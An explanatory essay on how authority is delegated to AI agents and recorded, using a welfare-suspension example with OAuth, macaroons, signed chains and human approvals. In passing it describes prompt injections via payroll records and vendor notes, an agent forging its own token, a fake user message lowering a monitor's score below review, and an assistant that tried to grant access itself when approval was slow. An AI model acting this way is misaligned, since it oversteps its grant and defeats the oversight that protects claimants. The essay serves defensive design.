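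This rule keeps the services that receive tokens simple, because the authorization server can consider the history when it issues the token. That works when one well-run server issues all the tokens. However, Jones lets each server decide whether to issue a token that names both parties, and sets no requirements for who trusts whom. Jones also suggests limiting the new token's scope but does not require it, so a server could give the matching agent a token as broad as the compliance system's and still comply.

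Several groups tried to fill these gaps in 2026 with internet drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and which lapse after six months. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, note that "act" records who was in the chain but not what limits applied at each step, and that the server writes it without any proof from the agent that delegated. They propose adding a record for every step. The server must sign each record, and they recommend that the delegating agent sign it too, so that neither can invent the step or deny it later. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, found no interoperable rules for validating a path across several exchanges and proposed six alternative profiles.

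*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a draft from Amazon, proposed one field for the agent and another for the principal, the person or system that started it, but allowed the second to stay empty when an agent operates independently. That is worrying because an enforcement system using a token with that field empty could prove which machine acted but not whose authority it used. In a revision the next month, Raut moved the principal into OAuth's existing subject field.

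A scope label such as "payments.suspend" also can't specify an amount, such as $2,000, or a period, such as 14 days. The IETF's 2023 standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replaces the label with a structured object. Its example is a payment, and the object lists the permitted actions (initiate, check status, cancel), the place where they apply and the amount. Each object has a "type", which determines what else it may contain.

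The standard does not include a way to describe the types. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the parties therefore depend on agreements made outside the protocol. Inside the department, one team can define a "payment suspension" type and tell everyone what it means. A bank that received the same object would see a well-formed request but would not know what the type meant.

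### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With OAuth, narrowing a grant normally requires another call to the server. In 2014, Google researchers introduced macaroons, a kind of credential that holders can narrow themselves.

A macaroon depends on a function named HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The issuer, here the ledger, has a secret K. It gives the macaroon an identifier and adds conditions, or caveats, c₁ to cₙ:

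σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ), for each caveat in turn

Each code serves as the key for the next. The macaroon consists of the identifier, the list of caveats and the last code only.

Suppose the ledger issues the compliance system a macaroon with three caveats: before 1 July, at most $2,000, at most 14 days. The system holds σ₃. To lend this power to a helper program for an afternoon, it adds a fourth caveat, "before 17:00 on 3 March", computes σ₄ = HMAC(σ₃, c₄), and hands over the longer list with σ₄. The helper can add a fifth caveat in the same way, but it can't remove the fourth, because that would require σ₃, which σ₄ doesn't reveal. When the macaroon comes back, the ledger starts from K, recomputes the whole chain, compares the last code and checks that every caveat holds. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a blog post by the cloud company Fly.io, shows the recomputation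 in nine lines of Python.

Every caveat in a macaroon, a type of access token, has to hold, so adding one can only narrow the grant. Hacking Distributed (2014), a computing blog, gave the example of an app that claims to need only your address book. You could add a caveat limiting the macaroon to the address book before giving it to the app.

Macaroons are weaker at showing whose authority a request carries. The chain of codes shows that somebody who held the earlier version added a caveat, but not who. Like a cookie, a macaroon works for anyone who has a copy, unless a caveat ties it to one user. The same key makes and checks macaroons, so if the department wanted banks to verify its suspension orders, it would have to give each bank the power to write new ones. The Fly.io post describes macaroons as more talked about than implemented.

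One successor, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, so anyone can check a token but only the holder of the right key can make one. Its limits are written as rules in Datalog, a small logic language. Some research systems have a language model choose the limits. One system that Zhou and Zhang survey sets a token's scope by how close each permission is in meaning to the task, and another combines that approach with macaroons. The cryptography then stops anyone downstream from widening the scope, but it can't correct a scope that the model made too wide at the start.

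### Credentials and mandates

OAuth tokens and macaroons are made for the service that will check them, while a verifiable credential is closer to a paper licence. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs claims about somebody, the holder keeps the credential and shows it when asked, and a verifier checks the signature. If the head signed a credential for the compliance system, a bank, a tribunal or the claimant's lawyer could check it without contacting the authorization server.

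Ramil and colleagues treat delegation as one layer of an agent's identity, alongside its cryptographic identifier, a fingerprint of the underlying model and a record of the agent's behavior. They include the fingerprint and the behavior record because somebody can register an agent properly and then swap the model behind the same identifier. A credential issued to "the compliance system" would remain valid after such a swap.

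*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth and the login standard built on it, OpenID Connect, with one credential that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a third that records the delegation from user to agent and the limits on it. A practical advantage is that many organisations already run OAuth and OpenID Connect servers.

The most specific records come from payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, users sign "mandates" stating what they authorise, and the protocol uses a hash, or short fingerprint, to tie mandates to the contents of transactions. The version Google announced in September 2025 had one mandate for a shopper who is present and signs the exact basket, and another for a shopper who leaves after setting conditions for a purchase, such as a price below $100 for a pair of shoes.

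Benefit enforcement looks like the second kind. The head signs the conditions in January, but nobody signs the individual suspension in March. A signed basket is much better evidence about a particular payment, although the signature proves only that the key signed it, not that a person understood the screen. Signed mandates also need protection against reuse. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lan and colleagues added a check that lets each mandate work only once.

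### The department's grant, field by field

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) combines OAuth's token format with the offline narrowing of macaroons, using public-key signatures. It is another individual draft, from the company Attenu, and has no official standing, but it defines narrowing precisely enough to encode the benefits grant.

The head signs token 0 for the director, the director signs token 1 for the compliance system, and the system signs token 2 for the matching agent. Token 0 has the same limits as token 1. The table shows tokens 1 and 2, with Asor's field names in brackets.

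| Field | Token 1, for the compliance system | Token 2, for the matching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's key (cnf) | The compliance system's | The matching agent's |
| Permission to suspend (authorization_details) | Action: suspend. Place: payment ledger. Amount: max 2,000. Days: max 14 | None |
| Permission to read (authorization_details) | Action: read. Places: declarations, payroll records. Pay period: prefix "2026-" | Action: read. Places: declarations, payroll records. Pay period: prefix "2026-02" |
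| Expiry (exp) | End of 30 June | End of 3 March |
| Position in the chain (del_depth) | 1 | 2 |
| Longest chain allowed (del_max_depth) | 3 | 3 |
| Fingerprint of the parent token (par_hash) | Hash of token 0 | Hash of token 1 |

Under Asor's rules, a child token may cover only actions and places that its parent covers, and may not expire after its parent. Every limit in the parent must also appear in the child and be at least as strict, because a missing limit counts as no limit. Read literally, this would require token 2 to repeat the $2,000 ceiling even though its holder cannot suspend anything. The limits are presumably meant to be compared separately for each permission, but an implementer would have to settle that.

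On 3 March the compliance system sends the instruction to suspend $1,240 for 14 days, together with tokens 0 and 1. The decision point goes through eight checks and refuses at the first failure:

1. Each token has a valid signature, and token 0's comes from the head's key.
2. The fingerprint in token 1 matches token 0.
3. The position numbers run 0, 1 and the chain is not too long.
4. Token 1 is no wider than token 0.
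5. Neither token has expired.
6. The sender proves that it has the private key that token 1 refers to.
7. Neither token is on the list of withdrawn grants.
8. The action fits token 1: it is a suspension, on the ledger, of no more than $2,000 and no more than 14 days.

The instruction passes. Nothing in the procedure requires a call to a server, except to fetch an occasional fresh copy of the withdrawal list.

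Suppose a sentence planted in a payroll record leads the matching agent to order the suspension itself. The agent sends the same instruction with tokens 0, 1 and 2. The first seven checks succeed because all three tokens are real and the agent has its own key. The eighth fails because token 2 contains no permission to suspend anything. The decision point can therefore refuse the instruction without detecting that the agent has been fooled. If the planted sentence had misled the compliance system instead, the same checks would have let through any suspension within that system's limits.

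Asor's draft requires a valid signature on every token but doesn't specify whose key must sign the later ones. The matching agent has copies of tokens 0 and 1, because it must present the whole chain. It could therefore write itself a rival token 2 that includes the right to suspend, stays within token 1's limits and carries the correct fingerprint of token 1. This token would pass checks 2 to 8, so only the first check, on signatures, could stop it. A careful implementer would add that token 2 counts only if the holder of token 1 signed it.

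The table also omits the limit of 500 suspensions a day. Asor defines five types of limit: a maximum, a list of allowed values, a list of forbidden values, a required prefix, and a rank in an ordered scale. A decision point can test each of these against a single request, but a daily total also depends on the day's other requests. One could add "suspensions today: max 500", but something would then have to keep the count, and Asor's procedure stores nothing by design.

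Delegating to several helpers makes this worse. If the compliance system gave ten helpers a token each, with a maximum of 500 suspensions a day, every token would satisfy the narrowing rule, but together the helpers could suspend 5,000 payments a day worth up to $10 million, ten times the head's limit. The rule A₃ ⊆ A₂ from the start of this example compares kinds of action and doesn't add up the number of actions across tokens. Asor acknowledges that the token format doesn't limit how many children a parent may have, and leaves that to whoever issues the tokens.

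### Reserving a limit before acting

Blackburn and colleagues, executives at the identity and payments company ChainIT, designed their protocol to handle this counting problem and changes in the grant itself. An organisation keeps one versioned record of who may do what, in which role and up to what amount, and the protocol checks the authority of both employees and AI agents against it. In their account, an agent has no authority of its own. Someone the record permits to delegate makes a narrower grant to the agent, and the entry for that grant names her, the agent and the version of the record she relied on. The entry proves what she granted and when, but whether the grant still holds must be checked against the current record when the agent acts.

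For each payment, the software then puts the transaction's details, such as payer, payee, amount and purpose, into a fixed format and computes a hash of them, so that any material change produces a different hash. It checks the agent's authority and the organisation's policies. It reserves the amount against the remaining limit in one indivisible step. It issues a credential only after these steps, and the credential works once, for that hash, and expires within seconds or minutes. The component that submits the payment recomputes the hash and uses up the credential.

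In their worked scenario, a finance director named Jane lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. An invoice for $3,800 goes through without human review. Later, two proposals of $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the month's allowance is left. If each request only checked the balance, both would go through. Because each must first reserve its amount from the allowance, one succeeds and the other fails. When the agent proposes $50,000 for a new supplier, Jane and a second approver must approve the hash of that exact proposal, and their approval does not widen the agent's standing grant.

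The compliance system would benefit from the same mechanism. If 499 suspensions have already gone out and two copies of the system are running at once, both might read 499 and each send another, and the department would end the day at 501.

The scenario is the only evidence Blackburn and colleagues give. They report no speed measurements, attack tests or deployment results, and the paper describes their own company's product. They are fairly frank about what the design cannot prevent, including a fraudster deceiving an approver, colleagues colluding, and an official source supplying wrong data. They also list a compromise of ChainIT's issuing infrastructure. This would be serious for a public body, because the evidence of a department head's authority would depend on a private company's keys.

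*Bounded Agents*, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, handles running totals differently. It keeps a history of each session and rejects combinations of actions that break its limits. Its guarantee assumes that the system admits actions one at a time, which a reservation ledger enforces.

### What each record carries

| Record | Actor | Principal | Limits | Running totals | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
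| OAuth with token exchange and rich requests | Current actor counts; earlier ones are history | Subject of the token | Any that the two sides have agreed to define | Not in the token | Only if the agreed type includes it |
| Macaroon | Unnamed, unless a caveat names one | Not recorded by the chain of codes | Any caveat the issuer can test | Not in the token | Possible as a caveat |
| Asor's signed chain | Holder's key at every step | Whoever controls the root key | Five types | Not in the token | No field |
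| Payment mandate | Agent, through its key | User who signs | Conditions, or an exact basket | Needs a separate check for reuse | Implied by the purchase |
| Protocol of Blackburn and colleagues | Registered agent or verified person | Named grantor, under a version of the record | Per transaction and in total | Reserved before each action | Recorded with the grant |

The choice depends on what people will later dispute. If the concern is that a helper program will exceed its task, macaroons are a lightweight solution. The claimant asked who stopped her money and by what right. To answer her, the department needs the names of both the actor and the principal, so a macaroon alone would be inadequate.

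Purpose is the hardest entry to check, even when the record has a field for it. Blackburn and colleagues' software fixes certain details before payment, including a hash of the purpose or invoice. The hash can prove that nobody changed the stated purpose afterwards, but not that the payment serves it.

### What a token leaves out

The welfare statute lets the head suspend payments to people who *appear to have broken the eligibility rules*. Token 1 omits this condition, so it allows the compliance system to suspend any payment of up to $2,000, even when nobody has evidence against the claimant. In this respect the token grants more power than the statute does, and a suspension can pass all eight checks and still be unlawful.

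Adding a field such as "breach detected: yes" would not give the decision point an independent check, because the compliance system supplies the value. A second source would have to confirm the evidence, and even then no field can capture the judgement in words like "appear", "reasonable" and "satisfied". A human delegate who received the head's memo would apply those words even if the memo omitted them, because she knows the statute and can ask the head about unusual cases.

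The software can also accept a grant that is invalid in law, or reject one that is valid. If the statute lets the head delegate only to staff of a certain grade and the director is one grade too low, the grant is invalid even though every signature in the chain is genuine. If a clerk forgets to renew a token on 30 June, the software blocks suspensions that the head may still lawfully order. Blackburn and colleagues handle part of this by keeping the record of a grant separate from whether anybody may currently use it, so that an expired identity document holds up a payment without cancelling the officer's role. They add that their evidence does not by itself guarantee that a court would enforce or admit it.

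A limit can also be lost in the system that carries out the decision. Suppose an old payment ledger can mark a payment "on hold" but can't record an end date. The decision point confirms that the suspension is for 14 days and the ledger applies the hold, but the claimant's money stays on hold after the 14 days unless somebody schedules its release.

### When the other side never agreed

So far, the managers of one department have chosen the keys, the vocabulary and the rules. Other organisations have to agree to them before they can act on a token. A bank that receives one must already trust the root key and know what "payment suspension" means. If it does not know the term and follows Asor's rule for unfamiliar limits, it will refuse the request, which is safe but means the payment is not suspended. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), another individual draft, existing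 specifications lack a common way to represent delegation across different kinds of token, and a common way for servers to signal which forms they support.

Better formats would fix much of that, but they would not oblige the other organisation to honour the grant. The same problem has come up in online shopping, where Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent in October 2026. A shopper can tell an agent what it may do for her, but that doesn't settle whether a shop has to deal with it.

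Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity in a similar dispute in November 2025, over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order that month. A better token would not have affected the judge's distinction, because even a perfect signed chain from each customer would have proved only the customers' permission, which nobody disputed.

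Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should control this choice. They consider whether a customer who may do something by hand in her own account may also have a software agent do it for her. In their view, this differs from a rival company demanding access because the agent has no claim of its own against the platform. Platforms have respectable reasons to refuse, including extra load, weaker signals for detecting fraud and the exposure of other people's data. They also have less respectable reasons, such as protecting the advertising that an agent would skip.

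Zhang and Xu's economic model compares three arrangements. If the platform decides whether to admit an agent, it can shut the agent out after the user and the developer have invested in making it work, so they invest too little. If the user decides, that problem shrinks, but the developer spends too little on safety because it doesn't pay for all the harm that a careless agent does to others. Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, in which a platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable standards, such as explicit authorisation, a way to withdraw it, audit records and limits on the rate of requests, and may refuse any other. Their simulations show that this can do better than either extreme, though they chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from a real dispute. The proposal also needs a certifier that both Amazon and Meta would accept.

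A public enforcement system is often in a stronger position than a shopping agent, because a statute can bind the other side. If the law obliges employers to give the welfare department their payroll records, a payroll company has no general right to refuse the matching agent's request. The company still needs to know that the request comes from the department and stays within the law's limits, and a signed chain can help with the first and part of the second. Where no statute applies, the department is in the same position as the shopper, and the payroll company can refuse the request even if the token is valid.

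## What a human approval proves

At the top of the welfare department's signed chain, a person touched a phone or typed a PIN, and everyone further down treats that as a decision. Suppose the department head, worried about the suspension of 3 March, wants a person behind each case as well, and orders a benefits officer to approve every suspension on her phone before the ledger acts. When a claimant complains, the department produces a log entry with a valid signature from the officer's key. To get from that entry to "the officer suspended this payment", it needs an argument like this:

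1. The signature is valid, so someone or something used the officer's private key.
2. The officer herself used it.
3. She saw the suspension that the ledger went on to carry out.
4. She understood it and chose it.
5. So the suspension is her act and, if her office has the power, the department's.

Cryptography establishes step 1 as long as the algorithm remains secure. Steps 2 and 3 depend on well-built devices and software. Step 4 depends on how people respond to their hundredth approval request, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

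### Whose hand was on the key

If a thief can copy the officer's key, step 1 can be true while step 2 is false. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses this and four other incidents to argue that the secrets AI agents now carry are too easy to steal.

Passkeys, the key pairs that many websites accept instead of passwords, remove much of this risk. The device usually keeps the private key in secure hardware and signs only after a human gesture. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices, so Ganesan recommends passkeys that stay on one device. The signed data include two flags. "User presence" means somebody touched the device, and "user verification" means the device also checked a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. NIST calls the purpose of this gesture "authentication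 intent" and describes it as a defence against malware that would otherwise log in through the owner's machine without her knowledge.

Neither flag identifies a person. The phone confirms only that someone matched a stored fingerprint or entered the stored PIN, so a colleague who knows the officer's PIN passes as her. Software can now imitate a person's voice and video, so approvals given that way can be faked. *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* (Khoury and Cerda, 2026) calls for systems to record how they established that a real person gave each approval, and with what confidence. Pindrop sells fraud detection for call centres and would benefit from such a rule, but the risk of faked approvals is real.

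An approval that the compliance system could have produced itself does not prove that the officer decided. Let p₁ be the probability of finding an approval in the log if the officer decided, and p₀ the probability of finding one if she did not. Finding the approval multiplies the odds that she decided by p₁/p₀. If the system can press the approve button in its own interface, p₀ may be as high as p₁, in which case the ratio is 1 and the approval does not change the odds. Requiring a passkey on a separate phone makes p₀ small, so an approval is stronger evidence that she decided.

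In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala accepts an ordinary signed-in session as proof of approval for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants proof the agent cannot supply, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that a live person is there.

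Typed approvals are especially weak because they reach the model in the same stream of text as everything else. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research deployment in which a monitoring model scored each action for danger from 0 to 10, and any score of 3 or more halted the action until a human decided. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so no human would have seen the action.

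*Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's response to NIST's consultation published in April, proposes tying every agent to a person from the start. It would build on personhood credentials, which let people prove that they are real and unique without revealing anything else about themselves. The person behind an agent would have a separate pseudonym for each service. Every signed delegation in the chain would trace back to that pseudonym, and the agent's authority would last only for its task.

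A credential that proves only that its holder is a real, unique person would help a shop or a forum that wants one accountable human behind each agent. It fits the benefits case less well, because the claimant needs to know that an officer with the right powers acted, and the credential doesn't show that. It also wouldn't stop the holder from lending out her phone. The department needs a credential that names an office, and it can issue one itself.

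Standards for steps 1 and 2 are being developed. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, formed a working group on how agents authenticate. The group is drawing on payment designs from Google and Mastercard.

### What the officer saw

A signed approval is useless unless the signature also covers the action being approved. Ganesan's design and the protocol of Blackburn and colleagues both tie each approval to the hash of one exact action. In Ganesan's design, software outside the agent's control sends a summary of the action to the officer's phone, and her passkey signs the hash.

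The officer reads the summary, but her key signs the hash. If faulty or hostile software displays a suspension of $124 and hashes one of $1,240, the signature is still valid but step 3 is false. Security engineers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". Ganesan proposes keeping the agent away from the software that writes the summary, but the design does not cover attackers with administrator rights on the machine, and nobody has built it in full.

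The approval also has to stay tied to what the person approved. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker paired a valid permission with a different request, and the engineers fixed the flaw by covering both with a single signature. Zabolotnii adds a rule that an approval lapses if the evidence, rules or software behind it changes before the action is carried out. If the officer approves a suspension at 10:00 and the employer corrects the payroll record at 10:05, the ledger should block the suspension until she has reviewed the case again.

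An approver may learn little even from an accurate display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains to run.

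Sometimes an approver can't see the problem because it lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The prompt shows only the tool, the recipient and the file name, all of which are acceptable. The benefits officer would have the same difficulty with a claimant whose payment the system suspends again every 15 days. Each request reads "$1,240, 14 days", and she can't spot the pattern unless the screen includes the history.

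### Ten thousand documents a month

In 2010, foreclosure cases in American courts showed that a genuine signature doesn't prove the signer made a decision. In states where lenders must go to court to take a house, they can often win without a trial by filing a sworn statement, called an affidavit, from an employee with personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and other foreclosure documents a month, which is about one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. In a deposition in a Maine case, he said that he did not read every paragraph, check that the exhibits were attached or sign in front of a notary.

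GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders paused foreclosures soon after. In 2012 five mortgage companies reached a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Among other things, it required people who sign affidavits to review the facts they swear to.

Stephan's signature was genuine, he held the right job, and the papers were in front of him, so steps 1 and 2 were true and step 3 was true in a weak sense. Step 4 was false. The lenders replied that most of the borrowers really were behind on their payments, which may well be right. But a court asks for a sworn statement so that it doesn't have to take the lender's word. Someone who signs every page he receives would also sign the wrong ones, so his signature adds nothing to the lender's claim. In terms of the earlier ratio, his p₁ and p₀ were both close to 1.

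### How many bad requests get through

Governments still rely heavily on human review. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found three types. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. Yet human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

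Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and look less hard for evidence against it. It affects experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. So the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when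 the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the benefits officer might take more care with a real claimant. Still, the catch rate would have to rise far above 13.6% to be a safeguard.

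Better approval screens do help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. One group saw a short description of the pending action, and a second also saw its exact details. A third saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence stating their combined consequence.

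The table uses those results, and Anthropic's, to estimate how much an approval would prove in the welfare department. It assumes that 5% of the system's proposed suspensions are wrong and that the officer performs as the participants did. The ratio is the share of sound requests that reviewers approved, divided by the share of bad requests they approved.

| What the reviewer sees | Sound requests approved | Bad requests approved | Ratio | Median time | Approved suspensions that are still wrong |
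|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission prompt | 97%* | 86.4% | 1.1 | Not given | 4.5% |
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 16 seconds | 3.1% |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 | 23 seconds | 2.5% |
| Instructions and full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds | 1.9% |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.5 | 33 seconds | 1.5% |

*Anthropic's approval rate in everyday use, since the experiment gave no rate for safe commands.

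With a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, the department would go from 5% wrong suspensions to 4.5%. The best screen would reduce that to 1.5%, but the officer would also refuse one sound suspension in seven. Most of the gain came from showing people more information. The further gain from spelling out the consequence is uncertain, because the study was small and the interval around that difference includes zero. When the violation ran through several intermediate files, participants approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two most detailed screens.

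Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. A simulated assistant took 18 actions over a day of emails and travel, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of those seven. This looks much better than Anthropic's figure, but the sessions were short, and some of the extra actions were fairly harmless, such as telephoning the airport, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of the other extra actions, which included reading private messages and posting the user's travels publicly.

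Interviews suggest why this happens. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver also lead people to approve. This matters for anchoring because a department might cite months of approvals by its officer as proof that she endorses the system's judgement.

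### Forty-three seconds a case

The officer's attention is also limited, whatever screen she uses. If she reviews cases for six hours a day without a break, she has about 43 seconds for each of the system's 500 suspensions.

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a little less than that with the two richest screens, and approved between a quarter and a third of the bad requests. A benefits case is probably harder. The officer may have to compare the declaration with the payroll record, check that they concern the same person and perhaps call the employer. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, she can complete 24 a day, and the department would need 21 officers to review all 500.

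Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for what an agent may do as evidence changes. Under the contract, human review counts only if a qualified reviewer can finish it by the deadline. The contract must name the reviewer's role, credentials and veto power, and it tracks the length of the queue. If no qualified reviewer has time, the system must defer the action or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval. In the welfare department, the 25th suspension of the day would have to wait, and the claimant would be paid in the meantime.

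Zabolotnii tested other parts of the contract on constructed cases involving coding agents, and none of the tests used human reviewers. The capacity rule therefore defines what counts as review, and no measurements support it yet. However, a department could check compliance from its own staffing records.

### Approvals that come too late

An officer might read each case carefully and still have no influence on it, because the suspension has already happened. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes that every approval record state whether the approval could have prevented the action. The paper describes software from Wang's own company, but its four classes are useful for any system.

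| Class of approval | Meaning | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The system can hold the action until somebody approves it | The ledger does nothing until the officer's signature arrives |
| Delegated runtime control | Another system enforced the decision, and the record preserves its result | A contractor's platform held the suspension and reports that its own reviewer cleared it |
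| Runtime-controlled | The action finished without a firm gate | The officer gets a notice and may object, but the suspension goes ahead meanwhile |
| Observe-only | Evidence arrived after the action | The officer ticks through a list of yesterday's suspensions |

All four would look the same in a log that shows only "reviewed: yes". The difference is large for step 5, because nobody can choose something that has already happened. The officer who ticks yesterday's list may usefully find and reverse errors, but the suspension's authority does not come from her tick.

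A system must also enforce approval where the action takes place. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission, as designers often intend them to. If the ledger accepts suspensions through a second interface, the officer's refusal on the first may not prevent the suspension. Vuppala proposes that the application itself refuse the agent's attempt. A separate service then makes the change, using the details in the approved record rather than the agent's account of them.

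### When a preparatory score is the decision

Florida's Supreme Court found it enough that a trained officer looked at each red-light camera image before the city issued a citation. European courts have examined more closely what the human contributes. The main provision, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards.

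In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked how the agency had calculated it, and SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to give an explanation it didn't have, and the credit agency, which had it, would have no duty to give it.

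The ruling doesn't define "strongly", and it concerned two separate companies. But its reasoning extends easily to a single department. If the officer approves nearly every suspension the system recommends, including the bad ones, a claimant in an EU country could argue that the recommendation is the decision. If that argument succeeded, the department would need a law authorising automated decisions, similar to the Australian deeming provisions, even though an officer had approved the suspension.

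The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had reached a similar result in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the company, because it holds the records of what its reviewers did.

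In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the procedure had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Such an explanation may be a claimant's best way to test whether the officer added anything to the system's recommendation.

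### Fewer approvals, in better places

Many security researchers accept most of this evidence and still think approvals can work if there are far fewer of them. Bucci and colleagues argue that when every action needs the same check, people sensibly grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions, so checks should depend on an action's consequences. Anthropic's data support the first half of this argument. About 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

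*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several alternatives to asking for approval every time. An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan. It can work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and ask only when it needs to reach outside. An administrator can also set tiers, so that some actions go ahead, some trigger a warning or an extra check, and some are blocked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends similar tiers and says agents should make mistakes reversible, so that users don't have to catch every problem beforehand.

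The best evidence for fewer approvals comes from Anthropic's usage data, in which users rejected 3% of requests for single commands but 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. People clearly engage more with a plan, but that doesn't prove that they are better at catching danger, because many of those rejections may mean only that the user wanted the work done differently. The fall in the testers' catch rate over a session, from 17% to 5%, also supports fewer approvals. But tiredness explains only part of the problem, since even the fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six.

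In Yan's study, cutting the number of prompts did not by itself produce more careful decisions. One group wrote rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and mostly chose "ask me". They saw 10.9 prompts on average, against 18 for people who were asked to approve everything, yet they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, against 40% in the other group. Part of the gap may arise because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and they were probably the more cautious ones. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group late in recruitment. Even so, that group blocked less overreach in total.

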